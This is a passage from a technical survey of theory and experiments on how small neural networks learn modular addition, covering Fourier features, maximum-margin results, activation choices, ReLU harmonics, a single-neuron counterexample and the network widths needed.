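Write m for the number of summands, since k already stands for a frequency. The averaging argument still applies to any term that omits a summand, because the correct answer takes every value as the missing summand varies. The logits must therefore contain a term that involves all m summands at once. Each term in the expansion of

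(u_1(a_1) + … + u_m(a_m))^d

involves at most d of them, so the lowest power that can work is d = m. Its expansion contains m! times the product of all the u_i(a_i). A quadratic network with one hidden layer therefore cannot add three numbers without errors, however wide it is.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the maximum-margin theorem to this task, with the activation x^m, untied inputs and the full table of p^m entries. A neuron now has homogeneity degree m + 1, so the theorem uses the L_{2,m+1} norm. For networks with at least 2^(2m−2)(p−1) neurons, the largest normalized margin is

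γ* = 2·m! / ((2m+2)^((m+1)/2) (p−1) p^((m−1)/2)).

In a network that attains it, each neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its m input phases, and every frequency appears. For m = 2, the formula and the width reduce to those of Theorem 7.

More summands strengthen the preference for one frequency. With m summands, a neuron's contribution depends on its energy z(k) at each frequency k through z(k)^((m+1)/2). A neuron that divides its energy equally between two frequencies achieves 71% of the single-frequency value with two summands and 35% with four.

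The width comes from an explicit construction. The cosine of a_1 + … + a_m − c, in angle form, expands into 2^m products of sines and cosines, and the construction uses 2^(m−1) neurons for each product. For three summands, four cubic neurons isolate a product:

24xyz = (x+y+z)³ − (x+y−z)³ − (x−y+z)³ − (−x+y+z)³.

This makes 2^(2m−1) neurons for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies. The paper acknowledges that a smaller width might be enough.

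It also reports a run with four summands, p = 47 and 2,944 neurons, exactly the width in the theorem. The network trained by stochastic gradient descent on half of the 47⁴ (about 4.9 million) entries. The purity of the input weights ended close to 1 for all neurons, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 23 frequencies. Runs with three and five summands gave similar results. The theorem assumes the full table, so these runs support the single-frequency and coverage predictions in a setting slightly outside its scope.

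### General polynomials and arbitrary groups

A polynomial such as x² + x is not homogeneous, so the argument that leads from cross-entropy to the margin does not apply to it. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) studies the training dynamics instead. The activation can be any polynomial of degree m with leading term x^m and no constant term. The network receives m elements of a finite group, in order, and is trained to return their product. It has untied inputs and one hidden layer. Training starts from vanishingly small weights and minimizes squared loss over all possible sequences.

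Marchetti and colleagues use inputs that are more general than one-hot vectors. They fix a vector x with one entry per group element and encode each element g by permuting the entries of x. For addition modulo p, the permutation is a cyclic shift by g places. The target is the encoding of the correct product. A vector x with a single 1 gives the one-hot code, but the theorem requires the entries of x to sum to zero, so this x meets the requirement only after subtracting its mean from each entry.

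The analysis uses alternating gradient flow, Kunin and colleagues' 2025 description of training from tiny weights. At first a neuron is too small to affect the output, and its weights slowly turn to increase its utility, which is the average inner product between the neuron's output and the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. The neuron then grows abruptly and helps fit that part. The loss drops, and the neurons that are still small turn towards the part that remains unfitted.

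Only the product of all m inputs contributes to the utility, since every other term omits an input and averages to zero. The polynomial's lower powers therefore have no effect at this stage. Marchetti and colleagues prove that a neuron of fixed length has the highest utility when all its weight vectors lie in a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if the irrep is complex). This is because, as in the margin proof, each irrep's share of the energy enters with the exponent (m+1)/2, which favors concentrating the energy in one irrep. So the preference for a single irrep does not require margin maximization or a norm penalty.

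The irrep with the highest score comes first. For an irrep R of dimension d, the score is

‖x̂(R)‖^(m+1) / (Cd)^((m−1)/2),

where ‖x̂(R)‖ is the largest singular value of the encoding's Fourier coefficient at R, and C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others. Coverage depends on the encoding too. A network that fits the target exactly must use every irrep that x contains, but it has no reason to use an irrep that is missing from x.

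Under a one-hot code with its mean removed, ‖x̂(R)‖ is 1 for every nontrivial irrep, so low-dimensional irreps have the advantage. On S_3, the sign irrep's score is 1.4 times that of the two-dimensional irrep for products of two elements, and 4 times for products of five. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on this group for lengths two to five, and the delay between the two irreps grew with length. But they also increased the initial weight scale with length and used a lower learning rate for length two, so length may not be the only cause.

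For addition modulo an odd prime, the one-hot code makes all the scores equal. The theorem assumes distinct scores, so strictly it does not cover the addition table that most of the other theorems study. Single-frequency neurons still have the highest utility, but the scores no longer determine which frequency comes first.

In the second half of the analysis, where the enlarged neurons fit their part of the target, Marchetti and colleagues assume without proof that these neurons stay within their irrep. They prove that the product terms do not push the weights out of the irrep, but the remaining terms might. In their runs, the neurons stayed more concentrated when the initial weights were smaller.

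Given this assumption, a large enough group of neurons fits its irrep perfectly, and all terms except the product cancel. The lower powers make this cancellation more expensive. For σ(x) = x² + x, it takes four neurons:

σ(x+y) − σ(x−y) − σ(−x+y) + σ(−x−y) = 8xy,

whereas two are enough for x² alone. In general, 2^m neurons can isolate a product of m inputs, or 2^(m−1) if the activation is the pure power x^m. No smaller number of m-th powers can do so, although deeper networks avoid this growth by combining the inputs in stages. For addition with the pure power, the construction of Marchetti and colleagues needs (m+1)2^(m−1) neurons per frequency, or 920 in total for m = 4 and p = 47. That number is sufficient for an exact fit under squared loss, while the 2,944 neurons above come from a theorem about the maximum margin.

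### Changing the activation after training

In their paper on modular addition, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with tied inputs and 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23. They then replaced the ReLU by other functions without changing the weights:

| Activation at test time | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 0.00000001 |
| \|x\| | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
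| x⁴ | 100% | 0.00003 |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| e^x | 100% | 0.0007 |
| log(1 + e^(2x)) | 100% | 0.001 |
| x | 4.1% | 4.25 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.89 |

Random guessing would be right 4.3% of the time.

The phases of the trained network explain the pattern. Each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, and the input phases within a frequency are evenly spread. Two neurons of equal size with input phases φ and φ + π have opposite input weights, but their output phases, 2φ and 2φ + 2π, are the same. When one neuron computes σ(s), the other computes σ(−s), and both multiply the same output vector. In the sum σ(s) + σ(−s), the odd part of the activation cancels and the even part doubles. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the network effectively uses only |x|/2, as He and colleagues note. The functions x and x³ have no even part. Their losses are higher than the 3.14 of a uniform guess, which suggests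 that the cancellation is imperfect and the remainder is misleading.

Larger false peaks at 2a and 2b may also explain why the loss rises for higher even powers. With tied inputs, the sum of two cosines of frequency k has the amplitude factor cos(πk(a−b)/p), which an activation x^n raises to the power n. If the phases are perfectly balanced and all frequencies are equally strong, the false peaks grow from 1/2 the height of the true one for x² to 2/3 for x⁴ and 4/5 for x⁸. The correct answer still has the largest logit, but by a smaller proportion. The loss also depends on the overall size of the logits, so the false peaks may not account for all of the increase.

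The test therefore shows that these particular weights use the even part of the activation. It doesn't show which activations can solve the task with other weights. The failure of x is inevitable, by the averaging argument, but the failure of x³ is not. Adding a constant δ to a neuron's total input, or subtracting it, gives

(s + δ)³ − (s − δ)³ = 6δs² + 2δ³,

so two cubic neurons can do the work of one quadratic neuron. With one-hot inputs, the network can produce this shift by adding δ/2 to every input weight. The leftover constant cancels across neurons whose output phases balance. The trained ReLU network had no use for such a shift, and its input weights are close to pure cosines with no constant part.

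The test also doesn't show that training with an even activation would produce these weights. He and colleagues report that training with the quadratic activation is often unstable. A few neurons whose phases happen to be well aligned at the start grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The paper suggests normalizing the gradient to prevent this. The quadratic networks of Morwani and colleagues came close to the maximum margin, but they had untied inputs, an L_{2,3} penalty and a learning rate that rose during training. The instability therefore seems to depend on the training setup as well as the activation.

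Marchetti and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained networks with different activations to add two or three numbers. Linear networks failed. ReLU networks learned the frequencies in much the same order as polynomial networks. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave a similar order with two summands, and tanh did with three. GELU networks with three summands and tanh networks with two seemed to learn several frequencies at about the same time. Marchetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the Taylor series at zero, which has no x² term for tanh and no x³ term for GELU.

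Tanh is odd, so it would presumably have failed the swap test as x³ did, yet networks trained with tanh learned to add two numbers. Marchetti and colleagues leave open how the networks did it. A shift like the one above cannot explain it, because their encoded inputs sum to zero, so adding a constant to the weights has no effect. The cubic term of tanh might explain it instead. It contains u(a)²v(b), and if u has frequency h and v has frequency 2h, squaring u doubles its frequency and yields the product needed for frequency 2h. Each weight vector in such a neuron would be a pure cosine, but their frequencies would differ, which violates the single-frequency prediction.

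### Sine networks

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that for any fixed m, a network with two sine neurons, tied inputs and no biases can add m numbers modulo p without error.

Such a network is easy to write down. Let S be the ordinary sum of the inputs, before reduction modulo p. The first neuron gives the number s the input weight 2πs/p, so its total input is 2πS/p and its output is sin(2πS/p). The second neuron adds π/(2m) to each of these weights. Over m summands this adds a quarter turn, which changes the sine to cos(2πS/p). With output weights sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p), the logit for c is

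sin(2πS/p) sin(2πc/p) + cos(2πS/p) cos(2πc/p) = cos(2π(S−c)/p),

and it is largest at the correct answer.

If the network has biases, a bias can provide the second neuron's quarter turn, and the same two neurons then work for every m. Without biases, Huang and Li construct a network of (p−1)/2 neurons for odd p that is correct on at least a fraction 1 − 1/p of the inputs at every length. A network with one unshifted sine per frequency would not be correct on every input, because every sine is zero when p divides S and all the answers tie.

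They prove that a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m−p)/(p+2) neurons to add m numbers modulo p exactly. If m zeros are changed to ones one at a time, the correct answer cycles through all p values about m/p times. Along this path, each ReLU neuron can bend the logits only once, and the logits are linear between bends. On a linear stretch, a logit that stops being the largest cannot become the largest again, so each new cycle requires more bends and therefore more neurons. For p = 23 and 1,000 summands, the bound is 40 neurons. For two summands it is negative, so it shows a gap between sine and ReLU only for long sums.

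Huang and Li also prove that no ReLU network without biases can be exact at two lengths that differ modulo p. A string of m ones produces the input vector m·e, where e is the one-hot vector for 1. Changing m rescales this vector and, without biases, rescales the logits by the same factor, so the network's answer stays the same while the correct answer changes. This argument depends on the missing biases, but the two-neuron sine network that works at every length has a bias, so comparing the two results overstates the difference between the activations.

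In matched training runs, sine networks generalized better than ReLU networks. They also stayed almost perfectly accurate on sums much longer than those in training, where the ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

The two-neuron solution helps show whether the prediction of many single-frequency neurons comes from the task or from the activation. Its output weights are sinusoids, but its input weights are a ramp, 2πs/p. Even without its constant part, the ramp has a purity of only about 0.61 for large p. Purity is also a poor guide to what a sine network computes. Because the inputs are whole-number counts, adding a multiple of 2π to any input weight changes the Fourier spectrum of the weights but not the outputs. The network uses only one frequency, so it also violates coverage. The maximum-margin construction needs eight quadratic neurons per frequency to isolate the right cosine. A sine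 neuron converts a sum of angles directly into a wave, so there are no squares to cancel.

Part of the prediction does follow from the task. For two summands, taking the Fourier transform of the averaging argument shows that the logits of any error-free network must contain at least one wave that has the same nonzero frequency k in a, b and c. A quadratic network can produce this wave only if some neuron has frequency k in all three of its weight vectors, but a sine network can generate it in the activation. The need for many neurons, and for sinusoids in the input weights, therefore comes from the quadratic activation.

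The constructions do not determine what training a sine network produces. The maximum-margin theorem does not apply because sine is not homogeneous. The polynomial theorem does not apply to sine networks with two summands either, because the Taylor series of sine at zero, like that of tanh, has no x² term.

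## ReLU networks: partial theorems, experiments and a counterexample

Neither the maximum-margin theorem nor the polynomial theorem of Marchetti and colleagues covers ReLU, which has a kink at zero and therefore no Taylor series there. But the activation swap showed that the part of ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 that matters is its even part, |x|/2. This part acts much like the square, though less cleanly.

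### The harmonics of a ReLU neuron

Suppose that both input weight vectors of a neuron are cosines of frequency k with amplitude 1, and write α = 2πka/p + θ_u and β = 2πkb/p + θ_v. The neuron's total input is

cos α + cos β = 2 cos((α+β)/2) cos((α−β)/2).

The linear half of ReLU keeps cos α and cos β in separate terms, which cannot identify the answer, by the averaging argument that ruled out linear networks. All the mixing of the operands comes from |x|/2, which here equals

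|cos((α+β)/2)| · |cos((α−β)/2)|.

The first factor depends only on the sum of the angles, and its Fourier series is

|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/π) · (cos 2θ / 3 − cos 4θ / 15 + cos 6θ / 35 − …).

With θ = (α+β)/2, the second harmonic, cos 2θ, is cos(α+β), the same wave that a quadratic neuron gets from its product term. But the ReLU neuron also produces higher harmonics that a quadratic neuron does not: cos 2(α+β), which has frequency 2k and is a fifth as strong as cos(α+β), cos 3(α+β), which has frequency 3k and is about 9% as strong, and an infinite series of ever weaker terms.

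The extra waves also carry information about the answer, so a ReLU neuron gains by using them. Take the average activation over all table entries with the same answer c. For large p it is

(2/π) · |cos(πkc/p + (θ_u+θ_v)/2)|.

When the output vector w has mean zero, the neuron's contribution to the average class-weighted margin is proportional to the inner product of w with this profile. Among mean-zero vectors of a given norm, the one that maximizes this contribution is a positive multiple of the profile with its mean removed, which contains the frequencies k, 2k, 3k and so on. Frequency k holds 95% of its energy. A pure cosine achieves 97.5% of the maximum, so including the other frequencies increases the contribution only slightly. Phase alignment still holds, because the component of frequency k has phase θ_u + θ_v.

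Multiples of k wrap around modulo p, and frequencies j and p−j are the same. For p = 23 and k = 5, the multiples 2k, 3k, 4k and 5k are the frequencies 10, 8, 3 and 2. Since p is prime, every nonzero frequency is a multiple of k, and a ReLU neuron can in principle have a small component at each of them.

### One gradient step from a pure cosine

He et al. calculate how training spreads a neuron's weights over these multiples. Their Proposition 6.3 covers tied inputs, the full table and cross-entropy in the small-logit regime, where each neuron evolves almost independently of the others. They assume that the neuron already consists of pure cosines of frequency k and let p go to infinity. In both layers, the ratio of the gradient's size at frequency rk to its size at k then falls as 1/r². The input weights receive only odd multiples of k, while the output weights receive all of them.

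The printed statement has this the other way round and restricts the output weights to odd multiples. The formulas in the proof restrict the input weights instead, and so does the experiment that accompanies the proposition. For a neuron with aligned phases, those formulas give the following ratios:

| Multiple r | Gradient on output weights | Gradient on input weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
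| 2 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.015 | 0.067 |

The output column repeats the series of |cos θ|. In the input column, the gradient at the third multiple is 60% as large as the gradient at the main frequency, which is larger than the 1/r² rule suggests. Input weights with exactly the shape of this gradient would have a purity of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the output weights.

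The second part of the proposition shows that if the phases are aligned, the gradient at the main frequency k points along the existing weights, so a step changes their size but not their phase. A step therefore preserves alignment under ReLU, as it does under the quadratic activation.

This result covers a single step from a state that already has the predicted form. It does not show that random weights reach that state, or how the harmonics develop once they begin to alter the gradient. To study that development, He and colleagues use an experiment with p = 23, in which every neuron starts with one frequency. The phases soon aligned. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that had started with frequency 1 had small components at 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. The main frequency still dominated, so the large third entry in the table did not lead to an equally large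 third harmonic.

### How pure are trained ReLU neurons?

The most definite figure comes from Morwani and colleagues, who in 2023 reported a purity near 0.9 for their ReLU network and almost exactly 1 for their quadratic network. The harmonics predict lower purity for ReLU. But the ReLU network was trained with an L2 penalty and the quadratic network with an L_{2,3} penalty, each with the exponent that suits the network's homogeneity degree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ReLU.

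Purity measures energy, which is the square of amplitude, so at a purity of 0.9 the rest of the weight vector is still a third as large as the main wave. If it were a tenth as large, the purity would be 0.99.

Later runs look cleaner. He and colleagues trained the ReLU network used in their activation swap from ordinary random weights with AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight. They fitted cosines to the weights of three neurons, and the fitted curves lie almost on top of the weights. A remainder a third as large as the wave would be obvious in such a plot, so these neurons were probably purer than 0.9. All 11 frequencies occurred, and the neurons had similar amplitudes.

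*Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports similar behavior in a harder setting, with p = 113, 2,000 neurons, untied inputs, a fifth of the table held out and a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. ReLU behaved much like GELU. Weight decay shrank most neurons, and each neuron that grew concentrated on a single frequency, with aligned phases across its three weight vectors. The paper's theory expands the activation around zero, so it does not apply to ReLU.

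These later results rest on fitted curves and scatter plots, and the runs differ from those of 2023 in optimizer, prime and inputs. The results suggest that 0.9 is not a fixed property of ReLU, but do not show what raises or lowers it. The attained margin is even harder to check, because the maximum-margin theorem gives γ* only for the quadratic activation and so provides no value to compare with a ReLU network's margin.

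### Pure cosines are enough

A ReLU network can add correctly without the harmonics. A proposition in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* considers a ReLU network with untied inputs and all weights set by hand. Each neuron has a prescribed nonzero frequency, two independent random input phases, and an output phase equal to their sum. All the weight vectors are pure cosines of amplitude 1. For any given pair (a, b), the probability that the network answers correctly tends to 1 as the width grows.

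The proof averages a single neuron's output over its random phases. Every term with a leftover phase averages to zero, including the higher harmonics and the terms that would create false peaks at 2a and 2b. Only the second harmonic of |cos θ| survives, and the expected contribution to the logit for c is

(4/(3π²)) · cos(2πk(c−a−b)/p),

which peaks at the correct answer. With enough independent neurons, their average comes close to its expected value. The proof bounds the probability of a wrong answer by

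2p · exp(−DΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

and D is the number of neurons. Extending the result from one pair to the whole table multiplies this bound by at most p², so it still goes to zero.

The bound is very loose at practical widths. For p = 23, it drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only at about 11 million neurons, whereas He and colleagues trained 512. It is loose largely because it allows for the worst case, in which every neuron has the same frequency and the closest wrong answer scores almost as well as the correct one. If the neurons are divided equally among the 11 frequencies, the expected gap between those two scores is 28 times as large, and the same argument gives a bound below 1 at about 14,000 neurons. A ReLU network can therefore be correct without covering every frequency, but full coverage makes the gap much larger.

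This argument proves that single-frequency neurons with aligned, random phases suffice under ReLU. It does not analyze training, so it does not establish whether gradient descent finds such neurons.

### Two theorems about training at a flat loss

Theorems about how ReLU networks train are rarer, and they apply to special starting points. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ask whether a network can improve on held-out pairs while its training cross-entropy hardly changes. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, untied inputs and no biases, trained on part of the table. Cross-entropy allows this because a network can classify every training pair correctly but with low confidence, which leaves the loss well above zero.

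Unlike ordinary gradient descent, their training rule takes steps of fixed length, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is nearly flat. For the hidden weights, they take the matrix of negative gradients, make all its positive singular values equal, and scale the result to length 1. For the output weights, they only scale the gradient to length 1. The hidden weights also decay a little at every step.

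They measure the features with what they call the Fourier fraction. They subtract from each neuron's activation its mean over the table, then calculate the fraction of the remaining energy, summed over all neurons, that lies in functions of a + b alone. Unlike purity, this measure describes activations instead of weights, and it does not show which frequencies a neuron uses.

One theorem trains on the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, just under half of the table. It requires p ≥ 101 and at least p(p²+3)/2 neurons, which is 515,302 for p = 101. For suitable step sizes, there is an open set of starting weights from which

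- the network classifies every training pair correctly throughout a finite window, with a cross-entropy within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a uniform guess;
- its held-out accuracy is 0 at 16 or more early steps and 1 at 16 or more later ones; and
- at those later steps, the Fourier fraction is more than 0.0998 above its initial value.

In the construction, a core group of neurons classifies the training pairs by a tiny margin and would also classify the held-out pairs correctly. Another group responds only to held-out pairs and initially causes them to be misclassified. As that group decays, the core's contribution dominates. A group of helper neurons has zero output weights, so it doesn't affect predictions. Its activations have no energy in functions of a + b, so its decay raises the Fourier fraction. A large part of the measured improvement therefore comes from removing irrelevant activity,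 and the theorem does not claim that any neuron becomes sinusoidal.

The other theorem replaces the special half of the table with a random split, in which each pair enters the training set with probability 4/5. For sufficiently large primes p and width p²(p−1)², it holds with probability at least 1 − 2/√p over the split. The cross-entropy now stays within 5% of a prescribed positive level, which can be arbitrarily low. Held-out accuracy starts at 0 and becomes high only at the end of the window. Yet if one freezes the hidden layer after the first step and fits a new linear output layer to the training pairs, the network already does well on the held-out pairs. The Fourier fraction rises at every step but remains of order 1/p.

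Kumar and Sankaranarayanan design the starting weights in both theorems, and in the random-split theorem these weights depend on the training data. They do not prove that training from ordinary random weights ever enters the regions they describe. Their results show that features can improve while the loss stays flat in a ReLU network of finite width trained with cross-entropy. Neither result is a ReLU version of the theorem that neurons select a single frequency.

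### The one-hidden-layer runs at p = 31

They also trained 20 networks of 512 neurons from random weights, each with its own random split of 768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs. These runs used the same normalized steps, with decay in both layers and large initial weights in the first layer. Before drawing the initial weights and splits, they decided to look for the effect between steps 4,500 and 12,000.

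Within this window, all 20 networks classified every training pair correctly at every step. The cross-entropy stayed near 1.5 (a uniform guess gives 3.43), and its largest value was 6.3% to 7.8% above its smallest. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The refitted output layer reached 90% by step 6,500 in every run, at least 3,000 steps before the network itself did.

The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116. The harmonic series gives this number a natural interpretation. For large p, a ReLU neuron whose two input vectors are cosines of one frequency with equal amplitudes has a Fourier fraction of

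(4/π²)(1/2 − 4/π²) / (1/2 − 16/π⁴) ≈ 0.114.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that the value for a quadratic neuron is 2/5. At the end of the window, the networks' value was therefore almost exactly what single-frequency ReLU neurons would give. This agrees with the prediction but does not confirm it, because the measure sums over neurons and ignores their frequencies.

The effect was sensitive to the prime. In separate groups of ten runs at p = 23, 31, 47, 61 and 101, a joint criterion on accuracy, features and the height of the loss held in 9, 4, 0, 0 and 0 runs. At the three larger primes, some training pairs remained misclassified within the window. (The same paper also trains deeper networks and transformers, with better results at larger primes.)

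### A single neuron that never selects a frequency

The simplest test of whether training favors one frequency in each neuron is a network with only one neuron. It was an open problem whether a single ReLU neuron that is active on at least one table entry at the start must, with probability one, end up with weights in a single frequency. Memana (2026) proves in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that the answer is no for every prime p ≥ 5.

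The neuron has untied inputs and no bias. It trains on the full table with cross-entropy, in continuous time and without weight decay. Memana measures the share of energy that each frequency holds in u, v and w together, after subtracting the mean of each vector. In both of his constructions, the weights approach a state in which all (p−1)/2 frequencies have the same share, 2/(p−1). This spectrum is as flat as possible, which is the opposite of frequency selection. The share is 1/2 for p = 5 and 1/35 for p = 71.

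In the construction of the main text, the neuron dies. Take p = 5 and start with

u = v = (0.5, −1, −1, −1, −1) and w = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The total input u(a) + v(b) is positive only for 0 + 0, where it equals 1. The correct answer there is 0, but w gives 0 the lowest logit. Gradient descent reduces the loss on this entry by simultaneously raising w(0) relative to the other output weights and making the neuron respond less. The outcome depends on which finishes first.

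Let s be the neuron's total input at 0 + 0, and let g be the amount by which w(0) lies below the other output weights. Both shrink during training, but the quantity

g² − (p/(2(p−1))) s²

stays constant. In the example it equals 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. When s reaches zero, g is therefore still √(3/8), or about 0.61. At that moment the neuron's activation is zero on every entry, all gradients vanish, and the weights freeze at

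u = v = (0, −1, −1, −1, −1) and w ≈ (−0.69, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08).

Each of the three vectors has four equal entries and one different entry. Subtracting each vector's mean leaves a multiple of a one-hot vector minus its mean, and a one-hot vector contains every frequency equally. If g had started below √(5/8), or about 0.79, it would have reached zero before s, and the neuron would have survived this stage.

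The exact share of 2/(p−1) depends on the symmetry of this start. For nearby starting weights, Memana proves only that the neuron dies and that its frozen weights are not pure. But these starts form an open set, so Gaussian random weights fall in it with positive probability, which is enough to refute a claim about probability one.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where the neuron comes to rest. In the main proof, the derivative there is set to 0. An appendix proves that, for an open set of starting points, the neuron dies whichever value between 0 and 1 is used. Memana developed this appendix in conversation with an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the first draft. He then reviewed and edited it.

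### Memorizing one entry

The same appendix contains the other construction, in which the neuron stays active and memorizes a single entry. The neuron again responds only to 0 + 0, but now w(0) is the largest output weight, so the answer is already correct. Training increases u(0), v(0) and w(0), which raises the confidence in that answer.

As u(0) grows, the neuron comes close to responding to other entries in the same row, such as 0 + 1. The correct answer there is 1, but the neuron favors 0, so any response would raise the loss. Training therefore lowers v(1) just fast enough to hold u(0) + v(1) at zero. The same happens in turn for every other entry in that row and in the matching column. The total input at 0 + 0 goes to infinity, and the neuron never responds to any other entry. The loss on 0 + 0 tends to zero, while the loss on every other entry stays at log p, the loss of a uniform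 guess. For p = 5, the average loss tends to 1.545, slightly below log 5 ≈ 1.609.

In this branch, the direction of the weights converges and each frequency's share tends to exactly 2/(p−1) from every start in an open set, without requiring symmetry. However, the starting conditions are so extreme that the correct logit at 0 + 0 already exceeds every other by more than p(p−1)/e. For p = 23 the gap is more than 186, so the probability of a wrong answer is below 10⁻⁷⁸ before training begins. The gradient would be too small to change a weight of ordinary size in standard floating-point arithmetic. Less extreme starts may well behave the same way, but the theorem does not cover them.

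The appendix also proves that a neuron can freeze in an impure state under full-batch gradient descent with any fixed step size, and when ReLU is replaced by a smooth approximation that is exactly zero for negative inputs. It does not cover momentum, minibatches or Adam.

The case of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), remains open. Softplus resembles ReLU, but its value and slope are positive everywhere, so a softplus neuron responds at least slightly to every entry. It cannot die in finite time or have zero response to the rest of the table, and both constructions depend on neurons being able to do so. These weak responses may eventually push every neuron towards one frequency, or they may only slow the same failures down. Memana's argument does not settle which.

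### What one neuron implies for many

A single neuron cannot learn the table, because it multiplies one output vector by a nonnegative number, so the same answer has the largest logit on every entry to which it responds. Its loss therefore cannot approach zero. Memana's result does not contradict the results about the margin that a network attains as its loss vanishes, or the maximum-margin theorem, which assumes a much wider network.

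It is more relevant to the early dynamics that He and colleagues study, because in the small-logit regime each neuron in a wide network trains almost independently of the others. The condition for dying compares the initial sizes of g and s, so it can hold however small the weights are. A neuron with these starting weights should therefore also die in a wide ReLU network if all the weights start small enough. So even in this regime, it cannot be true that every initially active ReLU neuron becomes pure with probability one.

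Such starts are rare, though. Both constructions need a neuron that responds to exactly one entry. If that entry is (a, b), then u(a) or v(b) must be positive. If u(a) is positive, all the other entries of v must be negative, or the neuron would also respond to some other entry (a, b′). The same holds with u and v exchanged. With independent Gaussian weights of mean zero, the probability that a neuron responds to exactly one entry is at most (p+1)/2^(p−1). For p = 23 the bound is about 1 in 175,000, so a network of 512 neurons would contain fewer than 0.003 of them on average. For p = 71 it is below 10⁻¹⁹. The bound covers only the kind of start used in the proofs, and single neurons may also fail to select a frequency from other starts.

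A dead neuron also has no effect on the network's output, because it outputs zero on the whole table. It can still lower the average purity if every neuron counts equally, which is a reason to weight neurons by their contribution to the output when testing the prediction. Weight decay shrinks the dead neuron's weights towards zero but doesn't change their impure direction.

Memorization is easier to observe in wide ReLU networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes a run in which 30% of the training labels were random. The network first fitted both the correct and the random labels, as the output weights from the neurons active on each pair to that pair's label grew. Under weight decay, this memorization later faded and accuracy fell again. Memorization in a wide network can therefore be temporary, whereas nothing would undo it in Memana's lone neuron, which trains without weight decay.

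## Width: enough neurons for every frequency

Memana's single neuron cannot learn the table, while the maximum-margin theorem assumes at least 4(p−1) neurons. Three thresholds lie between these extremes: the width at which some network answers every entry correctly, the width at which a network can attain the maximum margin, and the width at which neurons with random phases cancel enough of each other's noise on average. All three depend on how neurons of the same frequency combine.

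### What has to cancel

Take an aligned quadratic neuron of frequency k whose three cosines have amplitude 1, and write A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and C = 2πkc/p. Its contribution to the logit for c is

(cos(A+θ_u) + cos(B+θ_v))² cos(C+θ_u+θ_v).

Expanding this product gives nine waves:

| Wave | Size | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| A+B−C | 1/2 | 0 |
| A+B+C | 1/2 | 2θ_u+2θ_v |
| A−B+C | 1/2 | 2θ_u |
| −A+B+C | 1/2 | 2θ_v |
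| C | 1 | θ_u+θ_v |
| 2A+C | 1/4 | 3θ_u+θ_v |
| 2B+C | 1/4 | θ_u+3θ_v |
| 2A−C | 1/4 | θ_u−θ_v |
| 2B−C | 1/4 | θ_v−θ_u |

Only the wave A+B−C identifies the correct answer. It has the same phase in every neuron, so the neurons' contributions to it add up. The other eight waves average to zero if the inputs are untied and the two input phases vary evenly and independently across neurons.

With tied inputs, θ_u equals θ_v, so the waves 2A−C and 2B−C also have phase zero in every neuron. Therefore, no choice of phases removes the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

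Six untied neurons are enough for an exact cancellation. For each of the angles φ = 0, π/3 and 2π/3, use one neuron with θ_u = θ_v = φ and another with θ_u = φ + π/2 and θ_v = φ − π/2. Both have output phase 2φ. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the squares of the two neurons add up to 2 + 2cos(A+B+2φ). Multiplying by cos(C+2φ) gives

2cos(C+2φ) + cos(A+B−C) + cos(A+B+C+4φ).

When we sum over the three angles, the first and last terms vanish and 3cos(A+B−C) remains.

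### 4(p−1) neurons are sufficient but not necessary

The width in Theorem 7 comes from a construction with eight neurons per frequency. Morwani and colleagues state this width as a sufficient condition and do not claim that it is the smallest possible. The six-neuron group can replace the eight neurons because all of its neurons are aligned and have equal amplitudes. Repeating this group at the same scale for every frequency makes all the wrong answers tie and attains γ* with 3(p−1) neurons. For p = 71, this is 210 neurons instead of 280. Marchetti and colleagues' count for an exact fit under squared loss is also six neurons per frequency when there are two summands.

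A network that attains γ* needs at least six neurons per frequency. Within each frequency, all eight noise waves must cancel exactly when each neuron is weighted by the cube of its norm. Let s = θ_u + θ_v and d = θ_u − θ_v, and for each neuron compute the six numbers e^(i(js+ld)) with j = 0, 1, 2 and l = 0, 1. The ratio of any two of these numbers is the phase factor of a noise wave or its conjugate, so its weighted sum over the neurons is zero. The six numbers therefore form six lists, each with one entry per neuron, that are mutually orthogonal under the weights. N neurons allow at most N such lists, so N must be at least 6.

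Theorem 7 therefore still holds with 3(p−1) in place of 4(p−1), and no narrower network of this form attains γ*. The width 2Σd³ in the theorem for general groups also comes from a construction, and the theorem does not state that this width is necessary.

### Correct answers need far fewer

A single group of six neurons already answers the whole table correctly for any odd prime, since 3cos(A+B−C) is largest only at c = a + b. The width needed for correct answers therefore doesn't grow with p. The margin suffers, however. If a network uses some of the frequencies, with six neurons of equal size for each, its normalized margin as a fraction of γ* is

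(1 − 1/p) · min over d of the average of 1 − cos(2πkd/p),

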